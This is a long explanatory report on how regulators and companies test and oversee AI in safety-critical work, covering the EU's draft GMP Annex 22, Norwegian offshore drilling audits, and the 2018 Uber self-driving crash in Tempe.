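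Whether a 1% miss rate is good enough depends on how many defects the inspectors it would replace now miss. If the factory fills a million vials a year and one in 1,000 has a particle, a model that misses 1% of the defective vials lets through ten a year, while inspectors who miss 10% let through 100. Catching all of 30 defective vials in a test would be just enough to show that the model misses fewer than those inspectors, if their miss rate really is 10%.

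The calculation assumes that the tests are independent, that the labels are correct, that the company did not choose the model based on its results on these same vials, and that the test vials are a random sample of the defective vials the model will inspect. If the company took ten photographs each of 30 vials, it has 300 images but closer to 30 independent tests, and the bound may be nearer 10% than 1%.

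The last assumption is the hardest to satisfy. Suppose all the planted particles were large, but a fifth of the particles in production are small and the model misses half of those. Its miss rate in production is then at least 10%, even though the company correctly calculated a bound of 1% for large particles. Testing 3,000 more vials with large particles would lower the calculated bound but not the real miss rate.

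### Checking the reasons and allowing "undecided"

A model can also score well by using a shortcut. Under the PIC/S draft, companies should therefore record which features of the test data contributed to each decision and review them before approving the results. For images, the usual tool is a heat map, which colours the areas that most affected the output. If the company photographed all its planted defects in a tray with a small mark on it, the map might highlight the mark instead of the particle. The reviewers would then know that the high score is poor evidence that the model can detect particles. A map that highlights the particle is weaker evidence that the model works properly, because it shows which area the model used but not how the model used it.

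The company should also log the model's confidence in each output and consider a threshold below which the model returns "undecided", as San Diego's sepsis model labels some patients "indeterminate". The draft does not specify how to count these cases, and the choice affects the score. Suppose that of 300 defective vials, the model rejects 285, accepts three and marks 12 undecided. If the company counts only the vials the model accepted or rejected, the miss rate is three out of 288, or 1.0%. But a person has to inspect the other 12. If inspectors catch 90% of them, about one more gets through, and the whole process misses 1.4%. The real figure is probably higher, because vials that are hard for the model to classify are likely to be hard for people too.

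### After approval

Once the model is in use, the company has to evaluate any change to the model, the equipment or the process and decide whether to test again. This includes changes to the objects in front of the camera, such as glass vials from a new supplier. The company must fully justify a decision not to retest. It must also monitor the model's performance and watch for drift in its inputs, for which it could use the same control charts as a hospital. Since nobody rechecks most of the vials the model accepts, the company would need another way to find misses, such as putting a few vials with known particles on the line every shift.

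The draft lets a company test a model less thoroughly if a person makes the final decision. The company must then monitor that person's training and consistency, as it would for any manual task, and keep records of the reviews. Depending on the risk, the person may have to check every output.

A case from a European drug company suggests that people can check every output of an AI tool and still miss a serious fault. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a client that had built its own AI tool to classify deviations, which are departures from normal procedure in the factory. The tool proposed a risk level based on each incident's description, and the quality team approved it. Each classification looked reasonable. A periodic review compared several months of results by site and found that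 one site's deviations were always rated low or medium risk, although some should have been rated high.

The developers had trained the tool on data from a factory that made sterile products, while this site did packaging. The tool gave lower scores to reports that lacked words such as "sterile". The company had full access to its own model and data, and its staff read every output, yet they found the fault only when they looked at all the results together. The client now requires a formal assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site it has not been trained on.

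Bhandari does not name the client, so outsiders cannot check the details. But the account supports one of ISPE's objections to the draft, which is that companies could use automatic monitoring to alert experts to anomalies instead of having staff review every output. Counting the high-risk classifications at each site would have exposed this fault, if someone had thought to do it.

### The dispute over adaptive and generative models

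The draft allows only static and deterministic models in critical applications, which excludes models that keep learning in use and generative AI, including large language models. Companies may use generative AI for less critical work if qualified staff take responsibility for its outputs.

Industry groups want regulators to drop the exclusion. ISPE argues that companies should be able to use any type of model that they have rigorously evaluated and can justify based on its risks. It also objects that the draft divides applications into critical and non-critical without defining "direct impact", and that risk is a matter of degree. IFPMA finds the text too prescriptive and worries that countries outside the EU will adopt it through PIC/S. Both groups represent people who would benefit from looser rules, but the complaint about the missing definition is fair because a company cannot tell from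 the draft whether some of its tools count as critical.

The exclusion has little effect on the vial model. The company can still retrain its network on new images, as long as it tests the new version before using it. It cannot let the network adjust itself on the production line, because the 300 successful tests in the sample-size calculation describe only the version that the company tested, and an adaptive model may be different by the following week. IFPMA acknowledges that most current manufacturing applications use "locked" models. It suggests that regulators could in future approve a plan in advance, with performance criteria that each updated version must meet.

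The case against generative models is less straightforward. They can give different answers to the same question, but randomness alone is a weak reason to exclude them. A company can run each test case many times and measure how much the answers vary, and Drapeau points out that drugmakers already control variable processes, including the work of people. In Drapeau's view the bigger problem is that several of the draft's safeguards do not work well for a large language model from an outside supplier:

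- The company cannot show that its test cases were absent from the model's training data.
- When asked to explain an answer, the model produces more text, which may not describe how it arrived at the answer.
- The probabilities that the model assigns to words do not measure whether a statement is true.
- The supplier may change the model without the company noticing.

The first and last of these arise because suppliers disclose too little, so a company that trained its own language model from scratch could avoid them, but the second and third would remain. Drapeau proposes that companies qualify each person to use a specific version of a system for a specific task, and test whether that person can spot known kinds of error, such as an invented reference. But he concedes that people tend to trust automated answers and that reviewers must catch errors they may be unable to see.

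The draft attracted about 1,300 comments, according to notes of a February meeting (EMA, 2026). At that meeting, industry associations again asked for generative AI to be allowed in critical applications, and the regulators took no position. The regulators had finished reviewing the comments by April. *European GMP Regulations* (Paris, 2026) reports that many respondents opposed outright bans on specific technologies.

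EMA then reopened the question at a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026. According to its page on the event, *Good manufacturing practice*, EMA asked the experts how well guardrails, meaning technical limits on what a model can do, prevent invented data and wrong recommendations, and what evidence would justify relying on them. It also asked whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be enough.

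The first day of the workshop was public, and on the second the drafting group reviewed the contributions in private. EMA had invited academics, other regulators and industry experts, but its *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) gives the lead on all six topics to people from industry associations. Their experience of factories is useful, but they were also asking for the change. Before the workshop, Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the inspectors' group, said in Cell & Gene's interview *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (2026) that the drafters would consider judging models by their impact on patients and products instead of by whether they are deterministic. He also discussed requests for a section on training data, which the draft largely leaves out.

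As of early November 2026, Annex 22 was still a consultation draft and still contained the exclusion. The inspectors' group planned to give the European Commission a final text by the end of 2026, and EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) of a June meeting gave early 2027 as the publication date. Until a final version takes effect, companies in the EU follow the existing rules for computerised systems, which apply to AI without mentioning it.

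### What inspectors found at an American drugmaker

After an inspection, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) criticised a manufacturer's use of AI in a warning letter dated 2 April 2026, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026). The letter concerned how the company made its drugs. Earlier warning letters involving AI had dealt with whether an AI system was itself a medical device, according to a commentary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, *FDA's Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (2026).

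Purolea produced homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan, including products labelled for shingles and genital herpes. When FDA investigators visited for three days in October 2025, the owner told them that the company had used AI agents to write its drug specifications, procedures and production records to comply with FDA rules. Nobody had adequately checked these documents, which broke the rule that a company's quality unit must approve them.

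The investigators also found that Purolea had sold its drugs without process validation, the work that shows a manufacturing process reliably yields a product of the right quality. The owner replied that she had not known the law required it, because the AI agent had never told her. Reviewing the agent's documents for mistakes might not have revealed the missing requirement, so someone at the company needed to know the rules independently of the AI.

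AI was only a small part of the problem. The investigators saw insects and filth in the building, and the company had not tested its finished products for harmful microbes or adequately tested its ingredients for identity and purity. The factory would have failed an inspection without any AI, so the letter is weak evidence of how competent manufacturers use AI. Purolea stopped production. The FDA told the company that if it resumes, an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear anything an AI agent produces for manufacturing.

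The inspection worked because the investigators could walk around the factory, ask for records and question the owner. The FDA can follow up a warning letter by going to court or having products seized. But the investigators arrived after the company had sold its drugs, and some were still on the market and within their expiry dates when the FDA wrote the letter. The investigators also learned about the AI from the owner. If the owner hadn't told them, the FDA might have made the same criticism of the company's documents without mentioning how they were written.

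An inspector at the vial factory would have much more evidence to examine if the company had followed Annex 22. The inspector could check that the test plan and acceptance criteria were approved before the test, use the access log to see whether a developer had opened the test images, and use the record of uses to see how many attempts the model had needed. Under the draft, companies should also keep the test data and, where relevant, the physical test objects. Since the model is deterministic, the inspector could have the company rerun it on the stored images and should get exactly the reported score.

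To check whether the planted particles resemble the ones that get into vials by accident, the inspector could ask to see particles that the company has recovered from rejected vials or customer complaints and compare the two. Rerunning the old images cannot show this. IFPMA notes that inspectors often have little time and need more training in AI, so on a short visit they may review only the paperwork.

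## AI developers and safety experts in Norwegian offshore petroleum

Norway's offshore petroleum regulator, the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority (Havtil), supervises AI under general safety rules that don't mention it, whereas Europe's medicines inspectors have drafted detailed instructions for testing AI. Each company Havtil supervises has to work out for itself how a model could contribute to an accident and which tests would show that it is safe enough. The people who do this work need to understand accidents on oil and gas installations as well as AI.

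Havtil is most concerned about major accidents, such as fires, explosions and large spills, which can kill many people at once. People use most offshore AI only for advice, such as predictions of when equipment will fail, but some systems have begun to control drilling under human supervision. Equinor, Norway's largest oil and gas company, uses AI to monitor more than 700 rotating machines through 24,000 sensors, according to Offshore's *AI helping Equinor speed up seismic interpretation, well planning* (2026).

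### Rules that name no technology

Havtil's regulations mostly state the result a company must achieve and leave the method to the company. The certification company DNV reviewed AI risks for the regulator in *"State of the art" for responsible use of artificial intelligence* (Markussen, van der Meulen and colleagues, 2024). The review explains that most companies follow the industry standards the regulations refer to, because a company that uses another method must show that it is at least as good. At the time, there was no such standard for AI in petroleum.

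The central rule for new technology is section 9 of the Facilities Regulations. A company must set criteria for developing, testing and using the technology, and the criteria must reflect the conditions in which it will work. The company must then show that the technology meets the safety requirements, a process called qualification. The rule covers new valves and neural networks alike, so Havtil does not have to decide which kinds of AI to allow, whereas Annex 22 specifies which kinds are allowed. But a company that does not understand a hazard can write criteria that miss it, and Havtil may not find out until it audits the company.

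An incident on the Troll field in September 2025 shows why qualification matters. A crew on the rig Deepsea Bollsta cut through the steel casing of an old well while plugging it. About 930 kg of gas escaped with 114 people on board, one of whom suffered minor injuries, according to Offshore's *Equinor ordered to address well control measures following North Sea Troll incident*. The gas could have ignited. Havtil's *Equinor Deepsea Bollsta investigation of well control incident* lists among the causes a faulty calibration, which led people to misread the measurements and miss the gas, and the use of technology that had not been qualified for the purpose. Nothing suggests AI played a part, but a model that wrongly indicated a well was free of gas could contribute to a similar accident.

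### Uncertainty as part of risk

Since 2015, the Norwegian petroleum regulations have made clear that risk means the consequences of an activity, with associated uncertainty. That uncertainty includes how much anyone knows about what could happen. Lootz, Bergh and Heide (2025), who work at Havtil, write that companies sometimes use a narrower concept of risk and estimate the probability and severity of accidents largely from past incidents.

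The narrower concept works fairly well for stable, familiar processes. Norway has counted warning events such as gas leaks and well control problems since 1999, and companies have used the lessons to improve maintenance, procedures and training. But even these counts provide little information about rare catastrophes, and AI has hardly any history from which to make such counts.

Suppose a company is choosing between two systems for controlling the pressure in a well. The conventional system has failed dangerously three times in 30,000 operations, or once in 10,000. The AI system has completed 300 operations without a dangerous failure. That record doesn't show that the AI system is safer, because by the 3/n rule its true failure rate could be as high as 1%, a hundred times that of the conventional system. Even the 1% limit holds only if future wells resemble those in the first 300 operations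 and nobody changes the software.

Havtil defines risk to include this lack of knowledge, so the company should be more cautious. It could start with wells where a failure would do little damage, keep the conventional system running as a backup, or test the AI system further.

The definition does not specify how much caution is enough, and caution can also reduce safety. Lootz and colleagues report that the chief executive of a major operator said the biggest risk with AI is not using it. He was mainly talking about competition, but he also wanted AI to monitor safety equipment. If AI finds faults that people miss, delaying it leaves those faults in place. A company would need evidence from trials to know whether using AI or delaying it is the greater risk, and one way to get it is a limited trial with a backup.

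### The 2025 letter to companies

In May 2025 Havtil wrote to the companies it supervises to explain how its existing rules apply to AI. Its auditors had often met decision makers who knew little about this. The letter adds no new rules and sets no numerical thresholds.

Companies must have technical documentation for AI systems that they buy, upgrade or develop in-house. It may cover what data a system uses and how the company trained, tested and validated it. Havtil should have access to the documentation for audits and investigations.

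Test criteria must cover failures, hazards and accidents as well as normal operation. This is difficult because companies have very little data from accidents. A model that monitors a compressor might be trained on five years of normal operation and a few hours of faults. The developers can simulate more faults, but they need someone who knows how compressors fail to tell them which ones to simulate.

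Some safety systems must be independent of other systems, even if a company builds AI into them. The letter lists fire and gas detection, emergency shutdown and process safety systems. This is because the shutdown system has to work when the ordinary control system has failed. If both used the same model or sensor, a single fault could disable them together.

Companies must also maintain a model and its data for as long as they use it, much as they maintain a pump. They need a maintenance programme that monitors the model's performance and corrects faults and biases. Users need training and drills, and the model's display must show how uncertain its results are.

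### What Havtil's staff have seen since 2018

Lootz and colleagues at Havtil base their observations on audits, meetings with companies and suppliers, and commissioned studies. They met managers and AI experts who were new to the industry and did not know that they had to qualify new technology before using it. Developers' knowledge of major accidents varied greatly. The team found no requirement that development teams be competent in risk assessment, and no plans for developers to familiarise themselves with offshore work.

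The companies had people who knew the hazards, but they often had little contact with the developers. Some projects involved future users late, or asked them mainly about normal operation. Companies frequently left out safety delegates, who represent workers on safety matters, even when a project would greatly change how people worked. Specialists in how people work with machines had only a limited role.

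Many developers and managers told Havtil that their systems would be safe because a person would always be there to step in. They seemed unaware of research showing that people who monitor automation for long periods tend to lose track of what it is doing. They also tended to assess one person using one system, although a drilling crew works as a team with many systems at once.

Buying AI did not solve these problems. Suppliers did not always tell customers when they changed a product, and it was sometimes unclear who would maintain it. Some suppliers used customers' data without checking its quality.

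No one had reported an AI incident to Havtil. That is weak evidence of safety, because the industry had no criteria for what to report and Havtil had seen no systematic reporting inside companies either. Havtil's *Can artificial intelligence help improve learning from incidents* says that the most useful information on root causes is in companies' own reports, which are scattered across organisations and departments.

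The paper is good evidence that these problems exist, but it does not show how common they are. Lootz and colleagues do not name the companies, say how many projects they followed or count how many had each problem. A regulator may also pay most attention to the projects that worry it. But companies have a strong incentive to show a regulator their best work, so the projects it did not see may be worse.

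The authors also met AI developers who knew a lot about major accidents and were keen to qualify their systems. Developers disagreed, for instance, about language models that answer questions from a company's own documents. Some thought highly of them, while others strongly opposed using them in hazardous work because an invented answer or a small change in wording could distort safety-critical information.

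In a February presentation, *Kunstig Intelligens (KI)*, Lootz (2026) reported much the same problems, including companies that did not qualify AI systems and had somewhat unclear plans for maintaining their models. She again gave no figures.

### Automated drilling at Equinor and Vår Energi

Havtil's audit reports name companies and give details. The most relevant ones cover automated drilling, in which software controls drilling equipment while a driller supervises. Lootz lists automated drilling among the industry's uses of AI, but the audit reports do not describe the software as machine learning, and the companies bought it from suppliers. The reports are therefore only indirect evidence about in-house AI, though they show how a company can test software thoroughly and still miss a hazard.

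In 2022 auditors examined Novos, a drilling control system on the rig Askepott, which the contractor KCA Deutag ran for Equinor. *Report after audit of Equinor and KCA Deutag Askepott Oseberg South* (2022), by Petroleum Safety Authority Norway (now Havtil), describes seven breaches of the regulations. Equinor had mainly tested whether the software and its connections worked. The company could not point to any criteria for how drillers would use the system, and said only that users had taken part. It had planned to evaluate Novos on the first three mobile rigs before installing it more widely, but never carried out the evaluation. By the time of the audit, at least eight installations had the system.

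Drillers told the auditors that Novos sometimes did things they did not expect or understand. When in doubt, they switched to manual control. The arrangement relied on this human intervention, but staff had limited awareness of the risks of switching, and KCA Deutag had cancelled a planned action on the subject.

In September 2025, Equinor confirmed that it had put Novos on more rigs while its own assessment still rated the system "ready for first use". Havtil's *Order to Equinor technology development and use of digital well planning* (2025) calls this a serious breach. The regulator ordered Equinor to write proper criteria. Equinor also had to complete the qualification before using Novos on any more rigs, with a deadline of 1 June 2026.

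Vår Energi, another operator, had no process for qualifying technology when Havtil audited it in December 2025. It saw no need to qualify Novos, which it considered proven based on industry use since 2017, suppliers' own assessments and good experience elsewhere in the industry. But three months earlier, Equinor had still rated Novos as ready for first use. If each company treats the others' use of a system as proof that it works, a product can spread widely without anyone qualifying it.

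The auditors also found that Vår Energi's risk assessments for new technology did not clearly address major accidents. In February 2026, Havtil ordered the company to write criteria for the drilling systems before using them (*Vår Energi risk assessment and qualification of automated drilling operations*, 2026).

### Safety barriers and the roles of AI

Equinor has safety staff who understand major accidents. Three of them, Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen (2025), propose in *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk* that AI be assessed with the methods the industry already uses for other equipment. They start from safety barriers, which are measures that prevent a dangerous event or limit the harm it does. A barrier can include equipment, such as a valve that closes automatically, and tasks people perform, such as noticing a leak and shutting down a pump.

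Engineers often draw barriers in a diagram called a bow-tie. The dangerous event, for example a gas leak, goes in the middle. Its possible causes are on the left, with the barriers that should stop each one. Its possible consequences are on the right, with the barriers that should limit them, such as gas detectors and firefighting equipment. Ringstad and colleagues describe three roles that AI can have in a system of barriers.

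| Role of the AI | Example | What a failure could do |
|---|---|---|
| It is part of a technical barrier | A model shuts down equipment when it detects danger | The equipment keeps running |
| It affects how well a technical barrier works | A model looks for faults in safety equipment | A broken valve stays in service |
| It affects how well people perform a safety task | A model helps operators diagnose a problem | Operators look in the wrong place |

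Markussen and colleagues do not expect AI to become part of dedicated safety systems soon, because the standards for software in those systems are very strict. They expect companies to use it first to generate documents and code, and in the short term also in advisory tools, which have few established standards. A model that only gives advice can still contribute to an accident, but its developers may not think of it as safety equipment.

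The barrier approach is useful because it makes developers consider a particular installation and what else would stop an accident there, which a general accuracy test does not. Ringstad and colleagues acknowledge that the approach still needs practical tools, and they present no trial of it. Equinor's experience with Novos shows that a company can have good safety specialists and still introduce a system without adequately qualifying it.

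### A model for a flood of alarms

One of the paper's examples is a model that helps control room operators when a fault sets off so many alarms that they cannot identify the cause. The details that follow are invented.

A valve sticks on a gas platform and pressure starts to rise in a tank. Within two minutes, 200 alarms go off as other equipment reacts. An operator has to find the valve and relieve the pressure within eight minutes, or an automatic system will shut the plant down. Without help, the operator takes five minutes to do this.

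The company trains a model on its own alarm records to name the most likely cause. When the model is right, which is 90% of the time, the operator fixes the problem in two minutes. When it is wrong, the operator spends four minutes checking the wrong equipment and then needs the usual five, which makes nine. The average time is

0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 9 = 2.7 minutes

The developers could truthfully report that the model has cut the operator's average response time by almost half. But the operator has become less reliable as a barrier, because one response in ten now misses the eight-minute limit and none did before.

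If the platform has ten such faults a year, the automatic shutdown now has to work about once a year. If it fails once in 100 times it is needed, the tank will exceed its pressure limit about once a century. Whether that is acceptable depends on what would happen next and on the remaining barriers. The estimate assumes that the shutdown is independent of the model. If both use the same pressure sensor and it gets stuck, the operator could get bad advice just when the shutdown fails to act.

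A simple remedy is for the operator to drop the model's suggestion after two minutes without success, which makes the worst case seven minutes, within the eight-minute limit. But to think of this rule, the developers need to know about the limit, which they could learn from a process engineer but not from the model's code or training data. Markussen and colleagues make a similar point about operators, who in most cases need to understand the process more than how the AI works.

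The remedy also depends on operators staying in practice. Ringstad and colleagues warn that people can lose skills when AI takes over a task. If operators who have relied on the model for years need seven minutes to find a fault without it, the worst case is nine minutes again. The company should therefore test operators periodically in a simulator, with and without the model.

Developers who do not know how an installation works can misread its alarm records. On Askepott, KCA Deutag analysed one week of alarms a year, and its procedure did not specify whether the rig had to be drilling that week. A model trained on a week without drilling would have little data on the alarms that occur during drilling. Some applications the rig used from other suppliers had no access to the Novos alarm system, so the driller depended on a phone call from shore to hear about faults they detected, and even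 a correct prediction could arrive too late.

In-house development gives a company access to its model, and the company may also employ people who know the hazards. But the developers need to work with those people to gain that knowledge, and early enough to use it in the design. A supplier's developers who spend months with a platform's operators might understand its hazards better than a data team at the company's own head office.

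### How an auditor could test for knowledge of the hazard

Havtil already asks companies useful questions. For a model that predicts equipment failure, Lootz's list includes whether the data represent the equipment's real condition, how easily staff can spot a wrong result, and how uncertainty in the results affects the likelihood of a failure or the extent of the damage. A developer could answer many questions about training and testing from the project's files, but answering the question about damage requires someone who knows what happens on the platform when the equipment breaks.

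An auditor could ask the developers, without their safety colleagues in the room, how a wrong output could lead to an accident, what would stop it, and how much time people would have. The auditor could then ask the operators and process engineers the same questions and compare the answers. If the alarm model's developers had never heard of the eight-minute limit, the auditor would have found a gap that no accuracy figure would show.

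The auditor could also take the accident scenarios from the installation's risk analysis and check whether the model was tested on each one. The company should be able to explain any missing tests. A safety case, which sets out the argument that a system is safe, would make this check easier, but the auditor should still read the original test records.

Dates and decisions also help show whether a safety specialist influenced a project. If the specialist joined a week before launch and signed a form, that is little evidence of influence. An early hazard warning that led the developers to change the design is more convincing. On Askepott, the auditors compared a hazard study's stated purpose with its results. The study was supposed to identify new hazards from Novos, but its main recommendation was that the companies work closely together and introduce the system efficiently.

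An auditor could test developers' understanding with an unannounced fault in a simulator, such as a stuck sensor, by asking them before it runs what they expect the model and the operators to do. This is harder to prepare for than questions, because developers can rehearse answers, and harder than a written risk assessment, because a consultant can write a good one that nobody on the team understands. The auditor would need enough process knowledge to choose a realistic fault.

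What an audit finds also depends on whom the auditor interviews. At Vår Energi, Havtil interviewed three senior people and learned that the company had no qualification process. On Askepott, the auditors went offshore and held 14 interviews, including with the people who used Novos. The drillers told them that the system could make it harder to sense what was happening in the well.

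## A fatal road test and the duties of the tester

When Uber tested self-driving cars on American streets, it relied on a person to step in if the software failed, as many AI developers in Norway's petroleum industry do. Road tests also endanger people who never agreed to take part. On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

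The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates accidents without assigning legal blame. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had developed the driving software in-house and installed it in a Volvo SUV. The software drove the car around a mapped 11.2-mile loop, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

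### The last six seconds

Just before 10 p.m. the car was travelling at about 44 mph. It detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The radar picked up Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The software then kept reclassifying her.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
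| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

To predict an object's path, the software combined the object's previous positions with a typical goal for its class. For example, it predicted that a vehicle would continue along its lane. But whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the previous positions. A few consecutive positions would have shown that Herzberg was walking across the road, but the software rarely kept them long enough.

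The software also did not consider that a pedestrian might intend to cross the road away from a crosswalk, even though Uber knew that people do this. Its operators told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians, and Uber trained the operators for these encounters on a closed course with motorised dummies.

### Why the car did not brake

The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but delayed braking for one second. Uber had programmed this pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During that second, the software checked the hazard again and the operator was supposed to take over, but no alarm sounded when the pause began.

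After the pause, the software would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, although harder braking would have made the impact less severe. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

Uber had also limited how quickly braking could build up. By a rough calculation from the NTSB's figures, if the software had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact and stayed within its limits, the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph. With the same maximum braking force but the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph, which people are much more likely to survive.

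The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber's installation disabled it whenever the self-driving software was active. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. The braking system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a track with a dummy, and the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly.

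Uber switched Volvo's system off because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's, and because there was no rule for which system's commands the brakes should prioritize. Uber and Volvo had solved both problems by the time testing resumed nine months later. During in-house development, Uber had switched off a working safety feature before it had an equally good replacement.

### What the operator was doing

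The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. The car's inward-facing camera showed that she looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. She looked down again about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it.

An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react, and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Arizona's weak oversight, and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

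The operator knew that Uber banned phone use, so her behaviour was more than a lapse of attention. But the job made such behaviour likely. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. About 19 minutes before the crash, she took control three seconds after an alert that the system was disengaging. An operator who is used to getting warnings may stop looking for problems that the system doesn't flag.

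### Why people miss rare failures

Psychologists call it automation complacency when people monitor an automated system less carefully because it usually works. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) provided the first experimental evidence of its effect on performance. Their participants did two tasks by hand on a simulated flight display while an automated system watched the engine gauges and sometimes missed a fault. Participants caught about 33% of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant and about 82% when its reliability kept changing.

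Participants who only monitored the system detected its failures very well, however reliable it was. This supports giving a safety operator no other duties. But the automation in the experiment failed many times, whereas a test car may drive for weeks without a dangerous mistake. Monitoring is also tiring. In a driving simulator, people monitoring a partially automated car became worse at spotting hazards over a 40-minute drive.

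Better software can therefore make the human backup less reliable, and this can make the test more dangerous overall. Suppose a car makes a dangerous mistake once every 1,000 miles and its operator misses 5% of these mistakes, so one goes uncaught every 20,000 miles. If an update halves the car's mistakes but the operator relaxes and now misses 20%, one goes uncaught every 10,000 miles, which is twice the earlier rate.

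The problem also affects ordinary drivers. In 2026 the NTSB reported on two crashes, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, in which Fords using partial automation hit stationary cars, killing three people. According to the records, neither the drivers nor the systems braked or steered just before impact. Alcohol was also among the safety issues in the investigation, so complacency may not fully explain the crashes.

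### How Uber supervised its tests

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road while the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, who recorded events on a tablet. Uber said this allowed it to run more cars and that the tablet had made recording easy enough for one person. But the operator had to look away from the road occasionally, and no longer had a colleague who would notice if they used a phone. Fortune (2019) reported that other developers, such as General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, used two safety drivers.

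Uber could check its operators' behaviour because every car had an inward-facing camera, but supervisors rarely looked at the videos, usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 Uber caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy, of whom it retrained nine and dismissed the rest. The company kept records only of checks that found a violation, so nobody could work out what share of operators used their phones.

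A small amount of regular checking might have been enough. If a supervisor had looked at ten randomly chosen moments from the operator's last trip, the chance of seeing her look down at least once would have been

1 − 0.66¹⁰ ≈ 0.98

or 98%. One glance proves little, since operators also had to use the tablet, but several would have justified watching more of the video. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone at Uber had ever reviewed her recordings.

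Uber's cars had driven the Tempe loop about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles. By the 3/n rule, 50,000 laps without a death are compatible with a true rate of one death in about 17,000 laps, or 190,000 miles. American drivers cover roughly 90 million miles per death. Uber could not show from these laps that its cars were anywhere near as safe, so it needed other evidence that its controls would work.

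### What a safety management system contains

The NTSB recommended that Uber complete a safety management system, an organisation-wide way of finding risks, controlling them and checking that the controls work. Such systems are well established in aviation. They have four components, and Uber had weaknesses in all of them:

- Safety policy sets out methods and responsibilities. Uber's testing unit had no safety plan and no safety department. The head of operations also served as safety manager, without experience in the field.
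- Safety risk management identifies hazards and decides whether new controls are needed. Uber removed the second operator and Volvo's emergency braking without fully replacing the protection they gave.
- Safety assurance checks whether the controls work and looks for new risks. Uber had cameras but seldom reviewed the recordings.
- Safety promotion covers training and communication. Uber's phone ban was part of a larger policy booklet, and operators did not sign it separately.

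Under a working system, before Uber removed the second operator, someone responsible for safety would have listed what the second operator did, including things missing from the job description, such as discouraging phone use. Uber could then have measured how often operators looked away in cars with one operator and with two, and set a limit above which it would bring back the second operator.

The NTSB does not present data on how much these systems reduce accidents. A company could also produce all the documents without changing how it tests. Equinor, for example, had a qualification process but did not follow it properly for its drilling software. An outsider should therefore ask for examples of tests that the safety department delayed or stopped.

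### Which remedies would have helped

A second operator would probably have helped in Tempe, since an operator is much less likely to stream a show with a colleague in the next seat. But both operators can become complacent, and each may assume that the other is watching. The benefit is greatest if only one of them has to record events.

An attention monitor sounds an alarm when the operator looks away for too long. In the three minutes before the crash, the operator looked down 23 times. Seven of these glances lasted at least three seconds, so an alarm set to three seconds would have sounded seven times. The last alarm would have come about three seconds before impact. The NTSB estimated that a driver had to be braking fully about two seconds before impact to stop in time, which would have left the operator about one second to look up, understand the situation and brake. The earlier alarms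 would have been more useful, especially if a supervisor had received them and ended the trip. However, a camera cannot tell whether someone looking at the road is paying attention.

Shorter shifts would probably not have prevented this crash, because the operator had been driving for only about 45 minutes and the NTSB found no evidence of fatigue. Shift length still matters for other operators. Uber used to allow up to ten hours of driving. If attention declines within 40 minutes, even two hours between breaks may be too long.

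A simulation that included a pedestrian crossing mid-block with a bicycle would have exposed the fault without endangering anyone. Uber's own operator training could have suggested this scenario. However, *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues, 2024) describes a weakness of simulations and test tracks. Developers can tune a car to react to standard dummies, and it may then fail to react to real pedestrians with different clothes or appearance. Good results on a track are weak evidence of safety unless the developer can show that the scenarios resemble real traffic.

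Staged expansion means starting where a failure would do little harm and moving on only after meeting set criteria. Speed is an obvious thing to limit because braking distance rises with the square of speed. At Uber's maximum braking force, a car needs about 9 metres to stop from 25 mph and 29 metres from 45 mph, not counting the time before the brakes take full effect. Starting at low speed therefore protects pedestrians even when both the software and the operator are slow to react. But success at 25 mph is weak evidence of safety at 45 mph, so the company needs new tests at each stage.

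### What Uber changed

Uber stopped all road testing after the crash and resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. Each car again had two operators. A new camera system sounded a chime and notified a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. Uber limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a break after two.

The company also changed the software to keep an object's previous positions when its classification changed, allow for people crossing mid-block, and brake in an emergency without a pause. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on. Uber created a safety department, separated the people who trained operators from those who developed the software, and let any employee request a halt to testing.

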